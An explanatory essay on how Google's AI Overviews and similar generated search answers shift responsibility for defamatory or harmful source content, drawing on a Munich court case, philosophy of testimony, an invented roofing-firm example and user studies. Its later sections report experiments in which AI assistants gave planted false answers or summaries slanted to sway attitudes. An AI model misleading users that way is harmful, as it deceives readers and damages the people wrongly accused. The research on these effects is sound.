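# How synthesizing search results changes responsibility for objectionable source content

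## What changes when a search engine writes an answer instead of listing links?

For most of the web's history, search engines listed links to pages that matched a query, and readers chose which to open and judged what the author had written. Many search engines now also show a generated answer, which a language model (the kind of software behind chatbots) writes using pages retrieved from the web. Google introduced its version, AI Overviews, in 2024 and expanded it from seven countries to more than 200 within about a year. The Chinese search engine Baidu has a similar feature, and chatbots such as ChatGPT can search the web and answer in the same way. More generally, the term "AI overview" refers to any generated answer shown above or among ordinary search results.

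The operator is the company that runs the search engine, and the sources are the third-party pages that the engine retrieves or cites. Suppose a blogger accuses a shopkeeper of fraud. In a list of links, the accusation stays on the blogger's page, under the blogger's title and address. In a generated answer, it may appear as a plain sentence on Google's page, followed by a small link symbol. If the accusation is false, the shopkeeper can now blame both the blogger and Google, and the reader has less reason to find out who made it.

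Some objectionable content is unlawful, such as defamation, which is a false statement of fact that damages a person's or company's reputation. The accusation above would be defamatory if the shopkeeper never cheated anyone, and the shopkeeper could go to court. Other content is lawful but still harmful. A blogger who advises new parents to skip their baby's vaccinations breaks no law in most countries, but a child may catch measles as a result. Because there is usually nobody to sue over such a post, its reach depends mostly on what the operator chooses to rank, show or repeat.

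### The list of links

Google's guide to ordinary search describes three stages. In crawling, automated programs discover pages and download their text, images and video. In indexing, Google analyzes this material and stores it in a database. In serving, the software matches a query against the index and ranks the matching pages, using factors such as the user's location and device. The process is fully automatic, and Google accepts no payment for crawling, indexing or ranking. Under each link, the results page shows a snippet, a short extract from the page.

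A search engine's crawler collects more or less whatever is public, including objectionable content. The operator can then keep a page out of the index as spam, remove it after a complaint, or rank it so low that hardly anyone sees it. Ranking affects how many people see a claim, but not its wording. Snippets are a partial exception because they can leave out context. If a snippet drops "there is no truth in the rumour that" from the start of a sentence, only the rumour remains. Even then, the words come from the page, and the link to the page is right beside them.

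A search engine that only lists links is an intermediary, a service that carries, stores or points to other people's content, like a telephone network or a web host. A newspaper publisher, by contrast, answers for the paper's own articles much as an author does. Courts and legislatures have generally treated intermediaries more leniently. Germany's Federal Court of Justice explained why in a 2018 judgment on search engines, which LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, has since summarised. Nobody can reasonably expect an operator to check that every page is lawful before making it findable. A general duty to do so would put the whole business in doubt, and the public needs search engines because the web is too large to use without them. The operator also has no dealings, as a rule, with the people who wrote the pages, so it has no good way to find out whether a claim is true. The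 federal court therefore required an operator to act only after a complaint told it about specific unlawful content, and only where the violation was obvious at first glance.

That reasoning assumes that somebody else wrote the words.

### Snippets, answer boxes and autocomplete

Google was adding its own material to its lists of links long before it had a language model to write answers. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) point out in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that summaries, extracts and other selected content have been a growing part of its results pages for over a decade.

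The direct-answer box is the clearest case. In Google's version, the featured snippet, software copies a passage from a page and displays it apart from the ordinary links, often with the key words highlighted. The wording is still the source's, but the search engine's operator has chosen that passage from everything in its index and presented it as the answer. Anyone who reads no further has relied on that choice.

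Autocomplete, which suggests ways to finish a query as the user types, also differs from a list of links. When a user types a company's name, the search box may suggest "scam" as the next word, even if no web page contains that pairing. The operator's program forms the suggestion from other users' searches. For this reason, the German federal court held in 2013 that the operator is in principle responsible for suggestions, but has a duty to act only once it knows of a possible violation.

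For *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) ran roughly 1,500 Google queries about baby care and pregnancy. AI overviews appeared for 84% of them, and the older featured snippets for 32.5%. Only about 16% of questions beginning with "why" returned a featured snippet, while at least 80% of every type of question returned an overview. This is probably because a featured snippet needs an existing passage to quote, whereas a language model can write its own.

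### The generated answer

Google's generated answers draw on the same index as its links. They use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches relevant pages and the model writes from them rather than from its training alone. According to Google's current guide for site owners, a page is eligible as a source only if it is in the index and can appear in ordinary results with a snippet. So a page that Google has removed from search should not become a source, and the filters that protect the list of links also protect the answer. But writing the answer adds steps, and objectionable content can enter, vanish or change at each of them.

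A search engine that writes answers first has to determine whether to show one at all. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes overviews as a feature for queries where they add something to the links and confidence in their quality is high. The company tries to keep them off highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and they may not appear for breaking news. Hu and colleagues observed this filtering in their audit, where some overviews existed but were not visible to the user. These often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material.

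Next, the model turns the question into several related queries, which the system runs at the same time. Google calls this query fan-out. In Google's example, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the extra queries might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Search Engine Journal reported a similar account from Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, who said the system retrieves results for each sub-query and then combines them in one answer. The answer can therefore include material the user never asked about. For example, a neutral question about a company could lead to a search for complaints against it.

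The model then writes its answer from retrieved pages, which are often not the ones listed below the answer. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 overviews from US searches in March and April 2026 and found that 29.8% of the cited domains were absent from the first page of results for the same query. The five most cited sites were YouTube, Wikipedia, Facebook, Instagram and USA Today. Three of those consist largely of user posts, although the cited sites that the researchers could score were on average more credible than the first-page results (0.73 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). Google also warns of "data voids", uncommon or nonsensical queries on which little good information exists, so a poor page can be selected for lack of better ones. In June 2026 Google announced, in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*,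 a test of a setting that lets a site withdraw from generated answers while staying in ordinary search. If careful publishers use it more than careless ones, the answers will rely more on careless publishers.

The system selects passages from these pages that seem relevant to the question, and the model uses them to write an answer. The median overview in a March 2025 sample was 67 words long, according to Pew Research Center, and the median number of references in the 2026 collection was eight. Qualifications can easily be lost in so short an answer. "Two customers allege" may become "customers report", or the answer may repeat a false cure from a page that debunks it. Google concedes that its system may misinterpret web content or miss context, and it has had to add protections against satire. But a model can also leave out a defamatory line or add a missing warning to bad medical advice.

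The writing step can also produce a claim that none of the sources contains, which is what led to the Munich case. In January 2026 someone searched for a publishing company's name together with *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), a word that Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview opened with "yes", listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do about it. The court found that none of the linked pages connected the publisher to the dubious firms named in the overview. The system had apparently combined reports about different companies.

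Finally, a link after a sentence may not show where the sentence came from, though a reader might assume it does. An earlier version of Google's guide explained that the models identify more supporting pages while generating the response, so a cited page need not be one that the model started from. In the Munich case, the first source listed was a law firm's warning about another company, and it did not mention the publisher. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support 11% of the individual claims in the overviews they checked.

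### How many searches show one

Published estimates of how often a Google search produces an AI overview range from 14% to 98%, mainly because the researchers counted different people's searches.

Chapekis and colleagues at Pew used browsing records from 900 US adults who agreed to install tracking software, then reloaded the same search pages the following month to see which had an AI overview. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, had volunteers install a browser extension that recorded each results page as it appeared. Xu and colleagues used a program that typed each day's trending queries into a fresh browser. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) used a fixed set of 499 queries in each language. In July, Shopifreaks' *Google's AI Overviews now appear in 43% of searches* (2026) reported an estimate from Similarweb, a web-traffic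 analytics firm.

| Measured by | When | Google searches counted | Share with an overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | March 2025 | 68,879 distinct queries from 900 US adults | 18% |
| Hu and colleagues | published November 2025 | about 1,500 on baby care and pregnancy | 84% |
| Agarwal and Sen | January–February 2026 | searches by 1,065 US desktop users of Chrome | about 42% |
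| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | 55,393 trending US queries | 13.7% |
| Similarweb, in Shopifreaks | published July 2026 | searches in general | 43%, from 15% a year earlier |
| *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* | published September 2026 | 499 English and 499 Chinese queries | 97.0% and 97.6% |

The browser extension is the best of these instruments for measuring what ordinary people see, since it recorded real searches as people made them. Its sample was American, on desktop computers and fairly active online, so 42% is only a rough figure for that group in early 2026. Similarweb's figure is consistent with it. The figure from trending queries is low because just over half of them concerned sport, and many were two or three words long. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of trending queries phrased as questions, and for 84.3% of "how" questions. They also appeared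 more often on health queries (26.6%) than on political ones (7.5%). On Baidu, the September audit found overviews for 82% of Chinese queries and only 4% of English ones.

Searches are also getting longer, which raises the share that show an overview. Pew found an overview on 8% of searches of one or two words and on 53% of searches of ten or more. In AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search, a generated answer replaces the list for most queries. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2026 that queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional ones (Kanchwala, *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*). Similarweb counted 126 million visits to AI Mode in June 2025 and 279 million in May 2026.

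Most user counts come from the companies. Google reported more than 2 billion users of AI Overviews in July 2025, and in October 2026 Pichai announced 1 billion users for the company's Gemini chatbot app, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Chatbot totals are a poor measure of search use, because people also use chatbots for many other things. Similarweb estimated that only 6.8% of ChatGPT queries on US desktops produced an answer with citations in May 2026. Surveys are a better measure of what people notice. The *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a six-country survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, found that 54% of respondents remembered seeing an AI-generated answer to one of their searches in the previous week. A year later, the institute said in its podcast on the *Digital News Report 2026*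 that 10% of respondents worldwide had used a chatbot for news in the past week.

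## Whose claim is it once a source has been summarized?

When an accusation moves from a list of links into a generated answer, a reader will assume that someone now vouches for it, but it is hard to say who. Philosophers' distinction between using words and mentioning them helps here, as does their idea of testimony.

### Use, mention and testimony

A writer uses the word "Jim" in "Jim went to Paris" to talk about a man, but mentions it in "'Jim' has three letters" to talk about the word itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) gives these examples and notes that philosophers still disagree about exactly how to distinguish use from mention.

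A rough version of the distinction between using and mentioning words is enough for search, and it applies to claims too. Someone who writes "The firm cheats its customers" uses the sentence and is committed to its truth, while someone who writes "A customer posted, 'The firm cheats its customers'" mentions it and is committed only to the customer having posted it. A link with a snippet mentions the source's claim, but a sentence in an AI overview looks like a use of it.

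The difference matters because people believe most things on somebody's word. Philosophers call this testimony, a term that in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* covers any case where one person tells another something. David Hume thought we are right to believe people only because experience has shown that they are usually accurate about the kind of thing they tell us. Thomas Reid replied that children trust others before they have any such experience, and are right to. More recently, Elizabeth Fricker has argued that a hearer must at least watch the speaker for signs of untrustworthiness.

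Hume's and Fricker's accounts both need a speaker whom the hearer can assess. Hume's hearer reasons roughly that this person, or people like this, have usually been right about this sort of thing, so they are probably right now. A reader of an overview is likely to treat Google as the speaker instead of the anonymous forum member who made the claim. Google's overviews may have been right about the last fifty things the reader looked up, and this one may still be based on nothing better than the forum.

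### One complaint in five forms

Pellbrook Roofing is an invented firm. In March 2023 a member of a home-repair forum wrote: "Pellbrook Roofing take deposits and vanish. £900 gone. AVOID!!" In May another member replied that the roofers had arrived three weeks late because the firm's owner was in hospital, but had done a good job. Two other websites copied the first post without the reply. A local newspaper had also reported the fraud conviction of a man who ran Pellbrook Roofcare, a different business in a different town.

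A user about to pay a deposit types "is Pellbrook Roofing a scam". The system retrieves all of these pages, and the user might see any of the following.

| Form | What appears on the results page |
|---|---|
| Link with snippet | **Pellbrook Roofing: AVOID** (home-repair forum, March 2023). "Pellbrook Roofing take deposits and vanish. £900 gone…" |
| Quotation | A member of a home-repair forum wrote in March 2023 that Pellbrook Roofing "take deposits and vanish". |
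| Restatement | Pellbrook Roofing takes customers' deposits and then disappears. (link symbol) |
| Merger | Pellbrook Roofing takes customers' deposits and then disappears, and its owner has a conviction for fraud. (two link symbols) |
| Invention | Pellbrook Roofing changes its name regularly to avoid paying refunds. (link symbol) |

When search results link to the thread, the forum member makes the accusation, and the operator claims only that the page matches the search. The site's name, the date and the capital letters show what kind of page it is. A user who opens the thread will find the reply, and the firm can check its records of the job and answer underneath.

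The quotation also attributes the accusation to the forum member. The operator claims only that somebody on a forum wrote these words in March 2023. That claim stays true even if Pellbrook never cheated anybody, and it is easy to check, since a program can search the page for the quoted words. But readers won't see the reply unless the system quotes that too. Quoting may not protect the operator legally, because courts in many countries can hold people liable for repeating an accusation.

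The restatement accurately reports what the post alleges, but the claim now seems to be the operator's. It is about the firm rather than about what someone posted on a forum. Checking it would require finding out what happened to the customers' money, which nobody at the operator knows. Unless users click the link symbol, they have little reason to suspect that the sentence rests on one anonymous post.

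Neither source contains the merged claim, since the forum member never mentioned a conviction and the newspaper never mentioned Pellbrook Roofing. The links still make it look better supported than the restatement, and a program that checked each half separately might pass both, because one page does report vanished deposits and the other does report a conviction. To catch the mistake, a user would have to open both pages and notice that the names and towns differ. The firm would spot it at once but may never see the answer, because the same question can produce different answers under different models, prompts and platform rules, as *A Practice Auditing Framework for Large Language Model Use* (2026) points out.

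Mergers like this have happened to real people. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes a newspaper illustrator who was credited for the picture in a 2025 story about an old child-murder case. Google's overview then named the illustrator as the alleged murderer. Both names were in the coverage, and the system attached the accusation to the wrong one. Google quickly corrected the error.

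The invented claim has no human author. A user who follows its link finds a page about something else, and can't tell whether the claim is false or the real source is elsewhere. A company register would settle the claim that Pellbrook keeps changing its name. But if the invented claim were "staff become aggressive when customers complain", no record would refute it, and the firm would have to prove that its staff had never done this.

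### What a summary leaves out

A summary with nothing false in it can still lose most of what a careful reader would use to judge the complaint. Here, the summary omits the author, so readers can't consider whether "a member of a home-repair forum" was a customer, a competitor or a sacked roofer. It also omits the date and uses the present tense, "takes deposits", so a grievance from 2023 becomes a description of how the firm behaves today. The original's two exclamation marks and word in capitals show that the writer was angry, but the model's even prose could have come from a trading standards office. The summary also leaves out the man whose roof did get mended.

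The number of witnesses is easier to overlook. An answer that cites the forum and the two websites that copied it seems to rest on three complaints, when there is only one. Suppose that one roofing firm in a hundred is fraudulent, and that a complaint like this is ten times as likely to appear about a fraudulent firm as about an honest one. One complaint then raises the chance of fraud from 1% to about 9%. Three independent complaints would each multiply the odds by ten, raising the chance to about 91%, but two copies of the first complaint leave it at 9%. A reader who sees three link symbols and no authors can't tell whether the complaints are independent.

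What a text means sometimes depends on who wrote it. Shah and Bender's *Situating Search* (2022) gives the example of someone in the United States looking for a nurse's advice line. Hospital pages invite "you" to call at any hour, but "you" means patients of that hospital or members of a particular insurance plan. A list of links at least shows the hospital's name in the web address, while an answer that gives only the number leaves out who may call it.

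Their broader complaint is that synthesis hides the range of sources. If someone asks who can help them avoid eviction, the matching pages may come from local governments, charities and predatory companies. A list of results lets the reader see that all three kinds of organisation work in this area, but a paragraph blended from them doesn't. Ozturkcan (2026), in *Zero-click AI epistemic injustice and the governance of digital knowledge infrastructures*, makes a similar point about a student with a health question, who sees one short summary where there used to be a list of articles by doctors and medical associations.

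Shah and Bender wrote about Google's early plans for AI search, before AI Overviews existed, and some of their technical objections have aged badly. For example, they thought it was a category error to expect language models to handle arithmetic. But their point about hidden sources applies however capable the model is, because a reader given one smooth paragraph still doesn't see the list of sources.

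*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect these particular losses. It predicts that training preserves the general patterns of how people talk more reliably than it preserves who said something, where it came from, its exact wording, or what counts against it. That prediction is about what a model learns in training, but a search system can also read the pages as it writes, so it could keep the author, the date and the reply if its designers asked it to. A model could quickly write "One forum member complained in 2023 and another disputed it", and that sentence fits easily in an overview.

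Operators have a commercial reason to prefer the shorter version, since people like direct answers. In *The dilemma of the direct answer* (2021), Martin Potthast and colleagues trace how search engines went from listing sources to recommending a single source, and then to extracting an answer from it. They accept that users seem to want this, but argue that it has greater drawbacks for both users and developers than one would expect. A generated answer goes a step further than the systems they described, because its text need not come from any single page.

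### When the answer begins with "yes"

The word "scam" came from the user or from autocomplete, not from the forum member or the newspaper that wrote about Pellbrook Roofing. In a list of links the word does little harm, since it only affects which pages match. But if an overview opens with "Yes", the user's suspicion becomes its main claim, and the sources below seem to confirm it.

Questions can also carry a premise that a simple answer can't deny. "Why does Pellbrook Roofing keep people's deposits?" assumes that it does. Shah and Bender give a real example from 2021, when someone asked Google "What is the ugliest language in India?" and a text snippet named Kannada, which has about 40 million speakers. The proper response would have been to challenge the idea that any language is the ugliest. Anyone who answers the question as asked accepts its premise into what linguists call the common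 ground, which is what both sides of a conversation treat as agreed. Shah and Bender add that a direct answer suggests finality, while a list of links suggests places to look further.

The overview in the Munich case began with "yes" although the search wasn't a question. According to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, the court distinguished the overview from a list of results because it affirmed the query in this way, reworked the sources into a new account and included statements found in none of them.

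### Can a machine assert anything?

Somebody might object that a language model's summary is nobody's claim, because the model only produces strings of words. Schlangen (2025), a linguist at Potsdam, argues that assertion requires personhood and that language models do not assert because they are not persons.

The usual reasons for the first premise concern the speaker's mind. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, imagine ants that happen to spell out a true sentence about the capital of Chad in the sand. The ants assert nothing, because they neither understand the sentence nor intend to say it. Many philosophers add that an asserter must at least be able to believe or disbelieve what it says.

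Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, rely on a social requirement instead. People who make false claims are sanctioned when others stop believing them. For an entity to count as an asserter, others must keep track of its credibility, it must be sensitive to this tracking, and losing credibility must be bad for it. They illustrate the last condition with a thermometer that has a complaints button and recalibrates itself after enough presses. The thermometer responds to criticism, but nobody can really sanction it because it has no interests. Butlin and Viebahn think that losing credibility isn't bad for current models either.

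Chatbot output does resemble assertion in some ways. Developers tune chatbots to produce true and informative sentences. A chatbot can switch between stating, asking and making up a story, and we count a falsehood as an error in a statement but not in a story. It will also defend a statement, give reasons for it, or withdraw it. Williams and Bayne therefore reject a flat yes or no on whether chatbots make assertions, and suggest "proto-assertion", the kind of thing a toddler does when she answers "zoo!" to a question about her day. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, instead calls the exchange a game of make-believe, in which the words are literally meaningless but we can still learn from them.

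This dispute matters less to the roofing firm than one might think. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) takes up the old puzzle of why an airport announcement would be an assertion when an employee reads it out but not when a computer plays the same words. Fricker calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony", yet she accepts that a passenger who learns that the voice is automated still has good reason to believe the train times. Freiman (2024) reports this view in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, and also reports that philosophers commonly blame a machine's false output on the people behind it. A passenger who misses a train because of a wrong announcement complains to the railway company, and the company would have a weak defence if it replied that loudspeakers lack beliefs.

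### The operator as speaker

In 2013, Philip Nickel offered the standard account of how a company might speak through a machine. A father sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour. She says the words as his proxy, but the request is his and he is responsible for it. On this account, a person or company likewise makes the claim, and the model is only the means.

Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot has no clear father, because nobody at the company composed the sentence or has even seen it. They think the account works better in a case that Mitchell Green and Jan Michel discuss, where a police department sets up an AI system to issue traffic fines and stands behind whatever it issues. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, is more doubtful. He argues that treating chatbots as proxies can't account for the commitment a speaker makes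 to a particular hearer when telling them something. On this view, either these machines do not speak at all, or we need a broader notion of responsibility.

An AI overview seems to fall between the chatbot and the police system, and closer to the police system. The operator chose to put an answer on its own page, above everyone else's pages, for this query and not for others, because it was confident in the quality. The user didn't start a conversation with a chatbot. People at the company made the decisions that put the answer there, even if nobody there read the sentence about Pellbrook.

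Google withholds its endorsement of the claims in its overviews by warning that AI can make mistakes and that users should double-check. In *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?*, the philosopher Kenneth Boyd (2026) compares this to a friend who gives confident directions to a restaurant and adds that he is only human. If the directions are wrong, Boyd argues, the friend still owes an apology, because anyone that worried about being wrong could have kept quiet. This seems right for an accusation of fraud, but it is less persuasive for trivial questions, where most people would happily accept a quick answer that is occasionally wrong.

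Boyd also notices that technology companies describe their AI differently to suit the case. In Munich, Google argued that its AI merely passed on what other people had written. In a US lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, Character Technologies argued that its chatbot's output was protected speech, and the judge did not accept that argument. These are different companies, so neither has contradicted itself, but the industry would find it hard to defend both positions.

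### Does an overview only reflect the web?

Google's Munich argument amounts to saying that the overview only reflects what its sources collectively say. *A Practice Auditing Framework* supports a respectable version of this argument, describing AI output as a compression of a great deal of human experience rather than something the AI believes. But it also calls the output intermediate material that people should go on to question, and an overview that begins with "yes" does little to encourage that.

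One way to test the argument is to ask whether any source's writer would recognise the sentence as their own. The forum member would recognise the quotation and probably the restatement, but nobody would recognise the merger or the invention. The argument therefore holds for some overviews and fails for others, so the operator can't offer it as a general description of the product. The 11% of claims that Xu and colleagues found unsupported by the cited pages do not reflect those pages.

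The web has no single view for the overview to reflect, even where each sentence has a source. Satisfied customers rarely write about their roofs. The four pages the system retrieved contain one complaint, two copies of it, one happy customer's reply and a crime report about somebody else. To summarize these pages in a sentence, the system has to decide how much weight each one deserves, and that decision doesn't come from any of them. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI and testimony, suggests a useful approach to such cases: treating the AI as if it were a human informant, without claiming that it is one. If a human assistant read those four pages and told a customer that Pellbrook was a scam, we would hold the assistant responsible and wouldn't accept that the judgment came from the internet.

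Another way to decide whose claim a summary makes is to ask who could retract it. The law firm cited first in the Munich overview could not, because it had never written about the publisher. The publishers complained to Google, and according to the English translation of the judgment published by PPC Land (2026), later overviews for the same search explicitly warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the "dubious" company. No source had to change its text. LG München I treated the overviews as Google's own statements, and when an overview merges or invents claims, it is hard to see whose else they could be.

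## How do people read an AI overview compared with a list of results?

A false sentence in an overview does less harm if readers open the pages behind it. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) suggests that few do. Pew tracked the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to Google results pages with an overview, against 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the overview in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session, which Pew defined as leaving the browser for at least five seconds, on 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of pages without one.

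Most people didn't open a source from the plain list either. About two-thirds of all searches, with or without an overview, led to another Google page or to a site that wasn't among the results. So readers who compared several pages before believing anything were never typical.

Pew's measurements are slightly rough. It reloaded the pages a month later, so some people may have seen a different page in March than the one it reloaded. It also counted only the first three links in each overview, so the true share of clicks inside overviews could be a little over 1%.

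### Is it the overview or the question?

Whether Google shows an AI overview depends on the search. Someone who searches "british airways check in" wants a website and will click through to it, while someone who searches "how long to boil an egg" wants a number and might have read it off a snippet and left even without an overview. If overviews appear mainly on the second kind of search, results pages with overviews will get fewer clicks even if the overviews don't affect whether people click.

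Chapekis and colleagues, the Pew researchers, tried to correct for this with a regression, which in effect compares searches that are alike in length, grammar and the person making them. For short queries that weren't questions, the odds of a click were about half as high when an overview appeared, and the odds of ending the session were 60% higher. For questions, the odds of ending the session were less than 20% higher with an overview, and sessions ended more often after questions even without one. But a regression can only correct for what the researchers measured, and queries of the same length and grammar can differ in whether one line will answer them. The researchers accept that their data can't show cause.

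Agarwal and Sen ran an experiment in January and February 2026 with the browser extension that recorded their volunteers' searches. For 374 randomly chosen volunteers, the extension removed every overview and moved the results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. More than 95% of each group noticed no change or weren't sure. The table gives the findings from 70,132 searches, covering two weeks per person.

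| Kind of search | Outcome | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google had an overview | Clicks to websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google had an overview | Searches with no click | 72% | 54% |
| Google had no overview | Clicks to websites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Google had no overview | Searches with no click | 50% | 47% |

Overviews cut clicks by 38%, or by 39.8% in the paper's June 2026 revision, as PPC Land reported. The two lower rows are a check, since the extension changed nothing on those pages, and the two groups behaved alike there.

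The table also removes much of the doubt about Pew's comparison. When the overviews were hidden, searches that would have shown one drew 0.61 clicks each, only slightly fewer than the 0.66 on other searches. So, at least among these Americans on desktop computers, most of the gap comes from the overview itself rather than the kind of query.

The effect on clicks depended on the overview's position. More than 80% of overviews were at the top of the page, where they cut clicks from 0.60 per search to 0.32. Lower down, they made no difference (0.69 and 0.68). Google chose the positions, so the queries may also have differed between top and lower positions. An overview at the top cut clicks on the first ordinary result by about half. The effect was also larger for people over 37 and for those comfortable with AI tools.

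People were no more satisfied with Google when they had the overviews. Both groups gave almost identical ratings to the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. The researchers also sent 295 volunteers to AI Mode for every search. They clicked even less, at 0.36 clicks per search against 0.52 for ordinary Google, and liked AI Mode less. Many uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, so those who stayed probably minded it least.

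Overviews account for only some of the searches that end without a click. As many as 68% of US Google searches ended without a click in early 2026, according to an analysis by the research firm SparkToro that UCLA Anderson Review reported. In the experiment, 60% of all searches ended without a click with overviews, and 50% without them.

AI answers may affect reading differently when the operator controls the collection they draw on. Before launching its AI search, The Washington Post randomly gave 10,922 of its readers an answer citing up to five articles above the usual results, and gave 26,639 readers the results alone. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports that the answers made readers' collective attention more diverse and raised their shared consumption of information. But every source was a Post article, so the answers couldn't lead a reader to an anonymous accusation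 or away from a correction elsewhere on the web. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) compared 2.8 million search results on the open web and found that AI answers varied less than traditional results in every category of information.

### Where people look

Clicks don't show what people read on the results page. *An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026) recorded the eye movements of 36 people in a Melbourne laboratory while each did ten search tasks, such as finding out how much the average American gives to charity. The pages were copies of real Google results with an overview on top.

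Participants spent an average of 27 seconds looking at the overview and 15 seconds on the ten results below it, although the results contained 2.8 times as many words. The first result received 9% of their looking time. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, it received 31% on pages with only links and 20% on pages with a single direct answer at the top. The comparison is imprecise because the people, pages and tasks differed, but the first result's share was lower with an overview, as one would expect.

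People still looked mostly at the top left of the page, as they did before AI overviews existed, so an overview's position must explain some of the attention it gets. Allawati and colleagues suspect that people's interest in the overview explains some too, because people in an older study skipped advertisements in the same place.

Participants looked at the overview for longer but didn't trust it more. Of the 33 who answered a question about trust, 15 found the ordinary results more trustworthy, 12 preferred the overview and 6 had no clear preference. Eight mentioned the need to check AI summaries. Four complained that the overview didn't cite its sources, but the researchers had removed the links to suit the eye-tracking equipment, so the study can't show whether people look at links in an overview. It also left out health and politics, and nearly three-quarters of its participants had a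 master's degree or a doctorate.

Growth Memo's industry usability study, *The first-ever UX Study of Google’s AI Overviews*, found that 88% of users clicked "show more" to expand a shortened overview, but the median user scrolled only 30% of the way down. Search Engine Land's *Most users only read a third of Google’s AI Overviews* reported from the same study that 19% of mobile searchers and 7.4% of desktop searchers clicked on a citation. These are percentages of people, while Pew's 1% is a percentage of visits, so both could be right. If an overview about Pellbrook Roofing mentions the satisfied customer in its last sentence, many readers won't read that far.

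However, people may be reading more on Google's page. Search Engine Journal published an analysis of cursor movements in 846,000 US search sessions from February and March 2026, which found that users stay on Google longer when it shows an overview. Fewer clicks therefore don't necessarily mean less reading, but spending longer on a false summary doesn't help readers unless something on the page contradicts it.

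### When the answer is wrong

Someone who gets a correct answer from an overview loses little by not clicking through to the sources. It is more important to know how people respond when the answer is wrong, which laboratory experiments can test by planting errors in overviews.

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 90 Americans to imagine running a delivery service and choosing between pairs of cars. The better car had more cargo space for its length. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which gave written answers without links. Each person compared five pairs, and the researchers picked the last pair because the model usually got it wrong, confusing a car's cargo space when the seats are up with its space when they are down.

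| Outcome | Ordinary search | Language-model search |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Searches per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct, first four choices | 92% | 95% |
| Correct, last choice | 93% | 47% |
| Experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The tool halved the time participants took and reduced their accuracy only when it made a mistake. Nobody who received a wrong answer then reworded the question or checked one of the cars separately. Participants also rated the two tools equally reliable, so those who had been misled apparently didn't realize it.

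These results probably overstate the danger of a modern overview. Spatharioti and colleagues ran the experiment in spring 2023 with a model that couldn't read the web, and current models make far fewer mistakes of this kind. An overview also has a list of results underneath, but the list only helps readers who use it, and nothing in the wrong answer prompted anyone in this experiment to check.

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 917 people answered questions about short YouTube videos. One group had only the videos. The others could also ask an AI assistant that had access to them, and for some of these people the assistant gave plausible false answers in the last of three rounds. In that round, those given false answers who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video answered only about 20%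 of questions correctly, 29 to 32 percentage points worse than people without an assistant who had also skipped it. The gap was only 5 to 9 points among people who had watched it.

Participants' confidence averaged about 4.5 out of 5 whether the assistant was honest, deceptive or absent. Two rounds of correct answers had given them a reason to trust it. However, people who skipped the video chose to do so, and may have been less careful to begin with.

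The honest assistant raised accuracy by 27 to 35 points among people who skipped the relevant part of the video, so whether such a tool helps its users overall depends on how often it errs. Suppose a search tool gives a wrong answer to one question in twenty, and its users lose 46 points of accuracy on those questions, as in the car experiment. Over all their questions, they lose about two points and finish in half the time. Many people would happily accept that. But if the wrong answer is that Pellbrook Roofing is a scam, the firm bears most of the loss, while the user still saves time.

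*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) describes seven experiments with 10,462 participants, which suggest that people develop shallower knowledge from a model's summary than from web links, even when the core facts are the same. The proposed reason is that readers of a summary don't find and combine the sources themselves. Møller and colleagues review other experiments, in the United States and Britain, in which chatbots improved people's political knowledge about as much as Google Search did. These findings could both be true if people can learn the same facts without understanding them as well.

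### Harmful and disputed claims

The closest experiment to a test of overviews that repeat objectionable content used summaries about food and water. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results, with four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary of those results, written by an AI model that the researchers had instructed to favour either the benefits or the harms. The summary favouring raw milk listed help with digestion, allergies and immunity.

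The slanted summaries moved attitudes by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale, in whichever direction they leaned. Everyone had the same twelve results, so the summary contained no information that the comparison group lacked. The selection and prominence of the information changed people's minds. People spent about as long on the page whether or not it had a summary.
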